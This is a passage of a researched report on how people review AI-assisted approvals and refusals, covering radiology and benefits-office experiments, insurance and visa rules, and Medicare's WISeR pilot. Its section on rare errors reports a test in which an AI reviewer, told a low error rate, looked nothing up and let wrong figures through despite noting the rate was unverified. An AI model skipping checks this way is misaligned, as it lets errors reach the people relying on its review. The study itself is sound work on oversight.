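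| What the defect should lead to | Evaluations of defective files | Defective files rejected, without → with AI | Sound files accepted, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 73% → 82% | 82% → 91% |
| A smaller sum | 18 | 61% → 94% | 93% → 91% |
| An amended request | 44 | 86% → 89% | 69% → 82% |

There were so few defects that some of these changes mean little. The rise from 73% to 82% is only one more correct rejection (9 out of 11 instead of 8). The rise from 61% to 94% is more substantial (17 out of 18 instead of 11).

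Sound files were much more common, so improvement on them prevented more errors. In the "no judgment" row, students without AI wrongly rejected about 35 of 193 sound files, and students with AI wrongly rejected about 17. Wrong acceptances fell from three to two. For a court worried about wrong judgments against absent defendants, the overall gain in accuracy therefore overstates the extra protection from the most serious defects.

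When students without AI decided that a file failed the requirement on the last payment and time limit, they were right only 41% of the time (57% with AI). The court made the opposite error, approving every file of the same kind. The students had a checklist, no backlog, and more than twice the court's average time per case. These conditions may explain why they caught defects that the court missed, but confirming this would require a test with the court's own staff. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court.

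When a student ran out of time, the website marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied, which favoured acceptance. Students without AI worked more slowly, so they probably ran out of time more often, and some of the defects they "missed" may have been in parts they never reached. The default can't explain why students with AI accepted more sound files, because "satisfied" was the right answer for those.

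Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate with it than it was alone. The experiment shows how AI changed each kind of final error, but Worledge and colleagues don't report separately how often students corrected the assistant when it wrongly flagged a defect and when it wrongly passed one.

### Wrong flags and wrong clearances in radiology

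Several radiology studies report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. Bernstein and colleagues had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, once without AI and three times with invented AI results. Those results wrongly cleared four patients with lung cancer and wrongly flagged eight without it. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story, leaving five in the analysis.

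Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of the cancers that the AI would later mark as clear. When they saw the AI's wrong results, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented them. For the eight healthy patients, the rate of needless requests for a follow-up scan rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.

Which mistake did more damage depends on the measure. Misses rose about eight- to twelvefold, while false alarms rose by less than 70%. But false alarms rose by 29 to 35 percentage points, and misses by 18 to 30. The images also differed in difficulty, since the radiologists wrongly wanted a scan for half of the eight healthy patients even without AI. Each session had only 20 readings for measuring misses and 40 for false alarms.

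In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists gave second opinions on mammograms from 220 women. They could see what the first reader, either an AI or another radiologist, had marked. The second readers corrected 20 of 52 missed cancers and 193 of 394 false alarms, but they also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had found and raised 55 new false alarms.

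Two other studies give partial figures. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed 70% of the AI's wrong clearances. For wrong flags, the paper reports 76% in one sentence and 70% in another. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of scans for bleeding in the brain, the AI raised 293 false alarms and missed 45 haemorrhages, while radiologists who could see its output raised 4 false alarms and missed 12 haemorrhages. The radiologists must have corrected at least 289 of the AI's false alarms and 33 of its misses, even if the AI had also made all of their errors.

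| Images | Wrong clearances corrected | Wrong flags corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Bernstein and colleagues) | 67–79% | 14–20% |
| Mammograms (Sossavi and colleagues) | 38% | 49% |
| Fetal ultrasound | 30% | 24–30% |
| Brain scans | at least 73% | at least 99% |

On chest X-rays, readers caught wrong clearances far more often than wrong flags. On mammograms, they caught wrong flags somewhat more often, but the gap is small enough to be chance. Fetal ultrasound showed little or no difference. The evidence supports differences between tasks rather than a general rule that people catch one kind of error better. The share of wrong flags caught itself ranges from under 20% to nearly 100%.

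Within a single task, the catch rate also varies among wrong approvals and among wrong rejections. Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. An office's reviewers might likewise catch most wrong rejections based on a misread date but few based on a misread bank statement.

Counts of corrected errors can give a false impression of the share of errors that people catch. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 76 instances in which most radiologists rightly overruled the AI: 52 missed fractures and 24 false alarms. The AI may have missed more fractures than it raised false alarms, so these counts don't show that radiologists were better at catching misses.

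Experience helps people resist wrong AI advice, but how much it helps varies between studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, all the wrong advice was false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Experience protected readers less in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and others. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that wrong AI suggestions in that experiment cut correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to give the readers confidence in the system.

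Reviewers may also treat a machine's mistakes differently from a colleague's. Sossavi and colleagues found that when the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a second reader correcting it were about twice as high if it came from the AI rather than a person. Most of this difference came from false alarms. The second readers had seen a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures, and one of the paper's authors works for the company that makes the AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI.

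### Errors that only the rules reveal

Reviewers can catch some errors by comparing two numbers, but must understand a rule to catch others. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference with 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, with the source table on the same screen. The researchers had written the figures and planted the errors. They scored only each worker's last seven answers, which covered four wrong figures and three right ones.

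Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors where the figure was in the right place but didn't fit the definitions shown at the bottom of the screen. Only 21% of workers accepted one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know how companies report emissions from purchased electricity.

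A rejection can cite a correct fact but misapply the rule, as when a South African grant applicant is rejected over a deposit that is really a loan. The results of *Bias in the Loop* suggest that reviewers will catch many more false rejections based on a wrong fact than false rejections of this kind. Language models had similar trouble catching omissions in medical notes.

Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. More than half of the workers hadn't taken the attitude survey, and they performed much like those who favoured AI. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference, nor did showing three wrong figures at the start instead of three right ones. Beck and colleagues' experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many missed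 errors were due to automation bias.

### Why rare errors get through

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects, as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

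In the invented benefits office, 2.6% of approvals and 18% of rejections are wrong, so the prevalence effect would lead reviewers to miss a larger share of the false approvals. The effect depends on how rare the errors are, not on whether the software recommends approval or rejection. If half of the applicants were ineligible, errors would be rarer among the rejections, and reviewers would tend to miss a larger share of the false rejections.

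A perfectly rational reviewer would also catch a smaller share of rare errors, according to a model in Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*. Let *q* be the share of files with an error, *κ* the average number of minutes it takes to find one, *R* the minutes needed to repair it, and *C* the minutes that a missed error costs later. The chance of not yet having found an existing error falls exponentially with time, so after *V* minutes a share *q*e^(−*V*/*κ*) of files still contains an unfound error. Another minute of checking finds about 1/*κ* of those errors, and each saves *C* − *R* minutes. The minute stops being worthwhile when the share of files with an unfound error has fallen to

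*q*₀ = *κ*/(*C* − *R*).

This limit doesn't depend on how many errors there were at the start. If *q* is above *q*₀, the reviewer checks until a share *q*₀ remains, and so

catch rate = 1 − *q*₀/*q*.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and 600 minutes are lost if it is missed, so *q*₀ is 0.85%. With these values, the benefits office's reviewer would spend about 5.5 minutes on each approval and catch 67% of the wrong ones, and about 15 minutes on each rejection and catch 95% of the wrong ones. The calculation assumes that both kinds of error take equally long to find and do equal harm if missed, which may not be true in an office. But it shows that a lower catch rate for approvals isn't by itself evidence of careless reviewers.

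The reviewer in this model knows the true error rate. Lijo tested what happens when the reviewer has the wrong rate, using an AI reviewer instead of a person. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up the correct figures in company filings. Its instructions set costs for looking up a figure and for missing an error, which made a full check worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

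When the instructions gave the true rate of 30%, no wrong figure got through in 40 briefs. When they gave a rate of 3% instead, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 9 briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat such claims as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the 3% was unverified but still checked nothing.

The model corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, so its misses came from not looking. The people in the visual search experiment, by contrast, missed rare objects while looking for them. The test shows that an office using an AI reviewer could stop most of the checking by putting a vendor's optimistic error rate in the instructions. Lijo doesn't claim that it shows anything about the prevalence effect in people.

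### Approving without a written reason

Refusing a request usually requires a written reason and approving one usually doesn't, so a reviewer with too many files can save time by approving. Software companies have detailed records of this, because developers must often have a colleague review a proposed code change, and the system logs whether the colleague wrote anything.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that set out in June 2025 to double its developers' output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. Compared with early 2025, the company had 3.1 times as many proposed changes but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

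The share of changes that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with a silent approval stayed at about 50%. For every 100 changes before the increase, there were 310 after it. The number with comments rose from 39 to about 65, and the number with silent approvals rose from 50 to about 155. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, as automated reviews spread from 19% to 84% of changes.

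A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign that AI-written changes needed more repairs soon afterwards. These measures can miss serious defects, so they are evidence only against a sudden drop in quality. AI-written changes also drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes, which doesn't suggest that reviewers were approving them without scrutiny. The study shows that most of the extra volume consisted of approvals without comment, but it doesn't show that reviewers approved changes to avoid writing comments.

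*Bias in the Loop* tested the effect of extra work. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, and the other half also had to type the correct one. Those who had to type marked fewer figures as wrong, so they accepted more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. The two groups' accuracy was about the same (68% against 66% before statistical adjustment, and no clear difference after it).

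If caseworkers respond in the same way, requiring a written reason for each refusal would let more false approvals through, but would also protect eligible people from reviewers who see defects that aren't there. Requiring reviewers to justify every departure from the software's advice would discourage them from correcting false rejections as well as false approvals.

Even a record of the disagreement may discourage reviewers from overruling an AI. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in some sessions that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. The radiologists accepted 86.0% of the wrong flags when they expected the result to stay and 80.5% when they expected it to be deleted. They accepted 33.0% and 26.7% of the wrong clearances, a difference that could be due to chance. The study involved no real patients or lawsuits, so the effect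 could be larger in practice. Beck and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether loan officers would also hesitate to reject an AI's credit recommendation if they had to document and justify doing so.

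## Why do some rules let software approve but not refuse?

Rules that treat approvals and refusals differently usually let software approve a request but leave every refusal to a person, as Social Security Scotland does with the Scottish Child Payment. These rules automate different steps, so what a reviewer still has to check also varies.

### Visas for Canada and travel permits for Europe

A visitor to Canada who needs a visa must be both eligible for it and admissible, meaning not barred on grounds such as a criminal record. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has automated part of the eligibility decision. According to its *Advanced data analytics to help IRCC officers* (2022), the software identifies routine applications, such as some from people approved to visit Canada in the past ten years, and can find those applicants eligible. An officer, who can overturn that finding,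 then checks whether they are admissible and makes the final decision. The department says it assesses routine files 87% faster this way.

When the software doesn't find an applicant eligible, it passes the file to an officer. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses the same design for applications from spouses and partners. Its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) confirms that none of the department's tools can refuse an application or recommend refusing it.

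An officer might still treat a missing approval as a hint to refuse. Clinicians seem to have taken a similar hint in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, where they withheld needed treatments more often after the model deferred to them. The Canadian department trains its officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. Officers may find that training hard to follow if their experience suggests that the hint is usually right. In the invented benefits office, 1,800 of the 2,200 applicants without an approval recommendation are ineligible, so a caseworker who took the hint would be right about four times out of five.

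The European Union plans to let software approve travel permits without human review for visitors from 59 countries whose citizens don't need a visa. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will compare each application with EU databases and report any match as a "hit". Under Article 21 of the ETIAS regulation, *Results of the automated processing*, the system issues the permit automatically if there is no hit. If there is one, staff check whether the record really matches the applicant. If it does, or if they still doubt who the applicant is, a national office processes the application by hand. Frontex, the EU's border agency, expects the system to approve about 97% of applications within minutes and people to review the other 3% (*ETIAS/EES*).

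The 97% is a forecast, because ETIAS isn't operating yet. Frontex's page gives the last quarter of 2026 as the start, but Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed the launch indefinitely. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) reported that in mid-October there was still no confirmed date and the application portal wasn't open. *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026) described a start in 2026 as unlikely.

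The 97% is also not an estimate of accuracy. An automatic permit shows only that the databases contain no match for the applicant, and a claim that something is absent is the hardest kind to confirm. Border guards will still check the other conditions of entry, so they have a chance to stop someone who was wrongly given a permit.

### A clinician for every denial

Several US states have similar rules for *utilisation review*, in which a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139*, which takes effect in January 2027, allows AI to assist with this work, "including expedited approvals". If a denial depends even partly on medical necessity, the insurer may not issue it "solely on the output of an artificial intelligence system". A clinician competent in the medical issues involved has to review and approve the denial.

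Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), in force since June 2026, lets algorithms "process and approve" prior authorisation requests, but insurers may not use them "without human review to deny care" as medically unnecessary. The reviewing clinician has to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

Both laws still allow software to recommend a denial if a clinician makes the decision. California and Nebraska also forbid insurers to rely on AI alone to deny, delay or modify care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). In Arizona, an insurer's medical director must personally review each medical-necessity denial and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025).

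Texas went further with a 2025 law that forbids a reviewer to use an automated system to make such a denial "wholly or partly". If software recommended a denial, it may therefore be unlawful even with a doctor's signature. An earlier committee version, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025), was clearer because it also barred software from suggesting, recommending or assisting in a denial. The legislature dropped those words, perhaps to permit some assistance, but "partly" could still cover a recommendation that the doctor simply adopts. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes the Texas law as a ban on automated denials "without human oversight", which is narrower than the law's wording.

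| | Can software approve without a person? | Can it recommend a refusal? | Can it refuse without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian visitor visas | No, it can only find the applicant eligible | No | No |
| ETIAS (planned) | Yes | No, it reports a hit | No |
| Medical necessity in Colorado and Washington | Yes | Yes | No |
| Medical necessity in Texas | Yes | Unclear | No |

Colorado's law doesn't require a clinician when an insurer denies a claim only because the plan excludes the treatment, since medical necessity isn't at issue. The federal government may also challenge the state laws. The National Health Law Program, a patients' rights group, reports that a federal executive order directs the Justice Department to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but the group argues that an order can't override those laws by itself.

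### What insurers use AI for

Insurers were already much more interested in automating approvals than denials before most of these laws existed. Sixteen states surveyed 93 health insurers between November 2024 and January 2025, according to NAIC (2025), the association of US insurance regulators. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, gives the numbers for prior authorisation:

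| Type of plan | Companies | AI for approvals | AI for denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 76 | 52 (68%) | 9 (12%) |
| Small employers | 67 | 47 (70%) | 7 (10%) |
| Large employers | 66 | 45 (68%) | 5 (8%) |

These figures include companies that were only exploring the idea. They also count companies rather than decisions, so they don't show how many denials involved AI. An insurer that uses AI only for approvals may still deny many of the requests that the AI leaves to its staff. The Kansas Legislative Research Department cites a 2024 survey in which 61% of physicians were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing denials, but that figure doesn't measure the number of denials.

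AHIP, the insurers' trade association, has promised to use AI to speed up approvals and never to deny care as medically unnecessary without a clinician's review. Patient advocates replied that the industry's commitments "largely repeat existing obligations", according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey* reported that in an older survey of 193 car insurers, nine used AI models to approve claims and none used them to deny claims.

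### Does European law distinguish a yes from a no?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 22 doesn't mention whether the decision is for or against the person.

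Germany makes this distinction for insurance. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act allows a fully automated decision under an insurance contract if the insurer grants the request, as DSGVO-Portal's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* shows. A second clause allows some automated decisions on payment for medical treatment, including refusals, if the insurer provides safeguards such as human intervention.

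The government has tried to delete the first clause as unnecessary. The ministry responsible argued in 2023 that Article 22 protects people only from decisions that harm them, so an insurer needs no special permission to automate approvals. The German insurers' association (GDV) found this reading plausible, but its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* cited several legal commentators who think that Article 22 covers favourable decisions too. GDV wanted to keep the clause until the EU's Court of Justice settled the question. The government's bill of March 2024, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes*, still included the deletion, but the clause remained in the act in August 2026.

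GDV also describes a claim that would be only partly approved. A customer asks for 11 days of hospital allowance but sends a certificate that shows a stay of 10 days. Software could read the certificate and pay for 10 days at once, but section 37 doesn't permit this because the insurer would be refusing one day. A person has to handle the refusal, even though anyone could check it in seconds. Washington's rules on appeals also treat partial approval as a refusal. An insurer that authorises a less intensive service than the doctor requested has made an adverse decision, which the patient can contest.

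Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mostly treats approvals and rejections alike. Once its duties apply, providers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and can disregard or reverse their output. The one exception covers certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces. Two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the article doesn't require this confirmation when the system finds no match.

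### Harm to the person refused

Colorado's legislature justified its law by pointing to the stakes for patients. It wanted accountable clinicians to make coverage decisions, "particularly denials of care", because they can exercise professional judgement and software can't fully account for a patient's circumstances.

This argument is strong where a wrong refusal does much more damage than a wrong approval, as Cofone and Strandburg believe it does for food stamps. Even then, that difference alone wouldn't justify a complete ban on automatic refusals. Under the two-threshold rule, the software should refuse an applicant without human review when the probability that the applicant is eligible is below *c*/*B*, the cost of a check divided by the loss from a wrong refusal. A ban lowers that threshold to zero, which is right only if checks are free or the loss is infinite.

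But the ban on automated refusals is cheap when the software gives a decisive reason. Confirming "income above the limit" takes the benefits office 3 minutes, or $2 of staff time. If a false rejection loses $1,000, the ban wastes effort only on applicants with less than a 0.2% (1 in 500) chance of being eligible. Checking 1,000 of them would cost about $2,000, which an office might well accept in return for a simple guarantee that a person looks at every refusal. The guarantee costs more in health insurance, where a clinician has to read the patient's record. Its value also depends on how often reviewers correct wrong refusals, which a legal duty to review doesn't determine.

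A ban on automatic refusals doesn't prevent the harm caused by waiting, either. Airlines and other carriers will have to turn away travellers without a valid ETIAS permit, so someone whose application is still with a national office on the day of the flight will be unable to board, just as if the office had refused it. Such harm is a reason to forbid software from delaying care as well as denying it, as Washington, California and Nebraska do when AI is the only basis for the delay.

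### The duty to give reasons

Institutions usually have to explain a refusal but not an approval. In Texas, a notice of denial has to state the main reasons and the clinical basis. In Washington, it has to give the credentials and specialty of the clinician who oversaw the decision, so a patient's heart surgeon could point out that a dermatologist had overseen the refusal of a heart operation.

Software can also give a written reason, and sometimes that reason is complete. The hospital patient who reads "Your certificate shows 10 days" has everything needed to contest the missing day. The duty to give reasons is therefore a better argument for having people decide medical necessity than for having them decide dates and sums. In medical cases the reason is itself a judgement, and a patient who disputes it needs someone who can defend or change it.

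### How much would people see?

Letting software approve but not refuse can save staff a lot of work. If the invented benefits office let its software approve alone, staff would review only the 2,200 rejection recommendations. That would take 190 hours, compared with about 2,120 hours for all 10,000 files.

The 190 hours depend on the software stating a ground for each rejection. If the office copied Canada and withheld rejection recommendations, staff would have to search for the failed requirement themselves, which takes 9 minutes on average. Reviewing the 1,800 ineligible applicants would then take 270 hours and the 400 eligible ones 100, for a total of 370. The extra 180 hours could be worthwhile if automation bias is severe, because no caseworker would start from the software's suggestion to refuse.

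The share of errors that people see depends on who applies:

| | 8,000 of 10,000 eligible | 5,000 of 10,000 eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Files that people see | 2,200 (22%) | 4,750 (47.5%) |
| Errors in those files | 400 | 250 |
| Errors in files that nobody sees | 200 | 500 |
| Share of all errors that people see | 67% | 33% |

The rule works well when most applicants are eligible. People review about a fifth of the files, and those files contain two thirds of the errors. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in them, they correct 320 of the 600 errors overall. When half of the applicants are ineligible, people review more than twice as many files, but those files contain only a third of the errors. Reviewing rejections would still correct more errors per hour than reviewing approvals, so an office with few staff could reasonably start there. The approvals would still not be safe to leave unchecked,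 because they would contain the other two thirds of the errors.

### What one-directional rules miss

The obvious drawback is false approvals. In the benefits office, all 200 pass without review, and the office may never discover them unless it audits its automatic approvals. Canada's design is safer than ETIAS in this respect because an officer handles every file and can overturn a finding of eligibility. But an officer who assesses routine files 87% faster presumably spends little time questioning that finding.

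If software automatically approves a certain kind of file, people who don't qualify can also learn to produce that kind of file, especially when they get a decision within minutes and can quickly see whether they have succeeded. If a quarter of the 1,800 correctly rejected applicants in the benefits office worked out how to get approved, false approvals would rise from 200 to 650, and the share of errors that people see would fall from 67% to 38%. Staff would notice only that they had 450 fewer files to review, which might look like an improvement.

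This is a risk in principle, and how common it is depends on how easily applicants can fake what the software checks. An earlier visa is in the department's own records, so it is harder to invent than a payslip. Canada also has a tool that looks for patterns in applications that officers have confirmed as fraudulent, and the department uses those patterns to decide which new applications need further verification. It doesn't show officers the tool's output directly, to avoid biasing them. But because the tool relies on fraud that officers have already found, it may miss a trick that has always worked.

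The cost of a false approval often falls on someone who didn't make the request. Taxpayers fund wrongly paid benefits, and policyholders pay for unnecessary treatment through their premiums. An approved treatment can also harm the patient. One purpose of prior authorisation is to keep patients from getting experimental treatments and drugs for unapproved uses.

Sometimes an approval harms a particular person named in the decision. When a driver injures someone, the driver's insurer may pay the injured person's claim automatically, and the driver may face higher premiums. At the Los Angeles court, a rule that let software grant requests but not refuse them would let it issue default judgments against absent defendants, while the companies suing them would get human review before being refused. The equivalent safeguard for defendants would let software refuse default judgments but never grant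 them. A law meant to protect the person with the most to lose should therefore first identify that person, then require human review of any decision against them.

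## Does mandatory human review correct wrong refusals?

Requiring a person to review refusals gives someone the power to correct them, but doesn't ensure that the person reads the file. Medicare has been testing such a requirement since January 2026 in the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), which covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies there use AI to assess requests for 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine, and a clinician must review every denial. In Texas, many requests that initially fail are approved after a physician reviews them. But doctors in the pilot also describe denials that reading the file should have prevented.

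Doctors can also treat the patient first. The company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, according to the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme. A doctor who treats first risks not being paid.

### Denials, waits and warnings

The companies say their software can approve requests but not refuse them. Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington, told The Spokesman-Review that it uses AI only for approvals and that every denial involves a board-certified physician. The head of Humata Health, which handles Oklahoma, said 88% of requests with supporting clinical data get an "immediate yes", according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. The other 12% are the ones a reviewer might wrongly refuse.

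The Texas contractor, Cohere Health, approves about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. So 22 of every 38 requests that don't pass at first, or 58%, pass later. This is the best evidence from WISeR that human review changes decisions. But physicians didn't necessarily correct 22 errors, because the software may have made no recommendation on those requests, and some may have passed only after the requesting doctor sent more documents.

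The remaining 16% is about twice the refusal rate in Medicare Advantage. CMS chose the 13 services because it considers them prone to fraud or misuse, so the higher rate isn't by itself evidence of more mistakes.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the pilot's records and published about 1,000 pages in September 2026. EFF reports that two companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) describes the same release but gives 5,944 denials by two companies in three months. These totals conflict, so the number of denials is uncertain. Neither total is a count of patients, because a doctor can resubmit a refused request and have it refused again.

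A second release, in October, contained letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes the letters, which supply most of the last column here:

| State | Contractor | Reported decisions | Problem that CMS raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Cohere Health | Approved 62% at first, 84% after review | No letter in the release |
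| Oklahoma | Humata Health | Approved 88% of well-supported requests at once | No letter in the release |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Denied more than it approved | Blank or incomplete letters, "denial patterns that raise questions" |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | No figure reported | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Arizona | Zyter | No figure reported | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
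| Ohio | Innovaccer | Planned to approve everything at first | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline |

Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected. CMS also ordered Virtix to submit a plan to correct its slow decisions, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

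The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. At the University of Washington's four hospitals, authorisations that used to take one to three days now take 15 to 20, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026).

CMS says the pilot aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. It has some reason to worry about waste, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the 13 services, rose by nearly 700% in two years. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of WISeR, said that approval rates would probably differ at first from Medicare Advantage's. The agency also says that clinicians oversee all AI decisions and that it acts against contractors that perform badly. The letters support the claim about contractors, at least for delays and missing paperwork.

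### How many denials were wrong?

No one has published a count of wrong WISeR denials. Hanson points out that the letters don't show whether anyone lost medically necessary care. Successful appeals don't reveal the error rate, so independent clinicians would have to measure it by checking a random sample of denials against the full medical records.

Individual cases show how a refusal can survive mandatory review. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested approval for a neck injection and received a refusal about the middle of the back. An insurance supervisor at an Oklahoma clinic said that reviewers ask for scans already in the file.

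A reviewer could catch each of these errors with a simple check, comparing one stated reason for the refusal with the file. If the doctors' accounts are accurate, the reviewing clinician either skipped this check or made the error. Some doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled the facts, but Humata's chief executive said he hadn't heard of any such case.

Virtix says a denial may also result from missing paperwork, which the doctor can then supply. Anyone counting wrong denials would have to state whether the count includes such cases.

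*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the pilot's first six months. Compared with other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the pilot didn't change significantly. The data included patients who aren't on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients alone may have been larger.

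WISeR therefore probably reduced treatment. But use would fall whether reviewers refused useless injections or useful ones, and also if doctors stopped asking or patients were still waiting. Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center say the effect on patients depends on how well the companies distinguish unnecessary care from essential care, which the fall in use doesn't measure.

### What a contractor earns from a denial

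The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, says the contractors receive a share of Medicare's "averted expenses", calculated from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". If a patient wins an appeal, the contractor loses its payment for that case. Medicare's ordinary contractors are instead reimbursed for the cost of their reviews.

Terzo gives the share as up to 20%. Suppose a treatment costs $1,000 and the contractor receives the full 20%. The contractor earns $200 if it denies the request and the denial stands, and nothing if it approves the request or the patient overturns the denial. An overturned denial therefore leaves the contractor no worse off than an approval would have, apart from its own costs. If patients overturned 30% of wrong denials, the contractor would still earn an average of $140 per wrong denial.

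Taking back the fee can reduce the gain from wrong denials but can't turn it into a loss. For that, CMS would need a penalty. If *g* is the share of wrong denials that patients overturn, the penalty per overturned denial that cancels the gain is

penalty = fee × (1 − *g*)/*g*.

With a $200 fee, the penalty has to be $467 when patients overturn 30% of wrong denials and $1,800 when they overturn 10%, so it has to be larger when fewer people appeal.

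CMS also adjusts contractors' pay for quality, which includes the accuracy and timeliness of their decisions. EFF found that a low score cuts payments by only 5 to 10%. A contractor that lost 10% would still earn more if careless reviewing increased its paid denials by more than 11%. Contractors also have an incentive to keep doctors under review. CMS planned to start exempting doctors in July if at least 90% of their services were approved, so wrong refusals could prevent a careful doctor from qualifying.

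Cofone and Strandburg analyse such arrangements as *principal-agent* problems, in which an agent acts for someone else (the principal) but has interests of its own. In their account, the public is the principal, and whoever builds or runs the decision system may put private benefits ahead of social welfare. In WISeR, the patient bears the pain of a wrong refusal, the doctor's staff spend hours contesting it, and the government pays other contractors to hear the appeal. A WISeR contractor that weighed only its own costs would have little reason to pay a clinician for a careful second look.

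This evidence doesn't prove that contractors refuse care for money. All six work under the same kind of payment rule, yet Virtix denied most requests in its first months while Cohere eventually approved 84%. Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready, even though the formula rewards the opposite. Contractors also have reasons to behave well, since CMS can withhold their pay and may extend the pilot to more regions and services. A fairer test of the incentive would compare their decisions with those of Medicare's ordinary contractors on similar requests.

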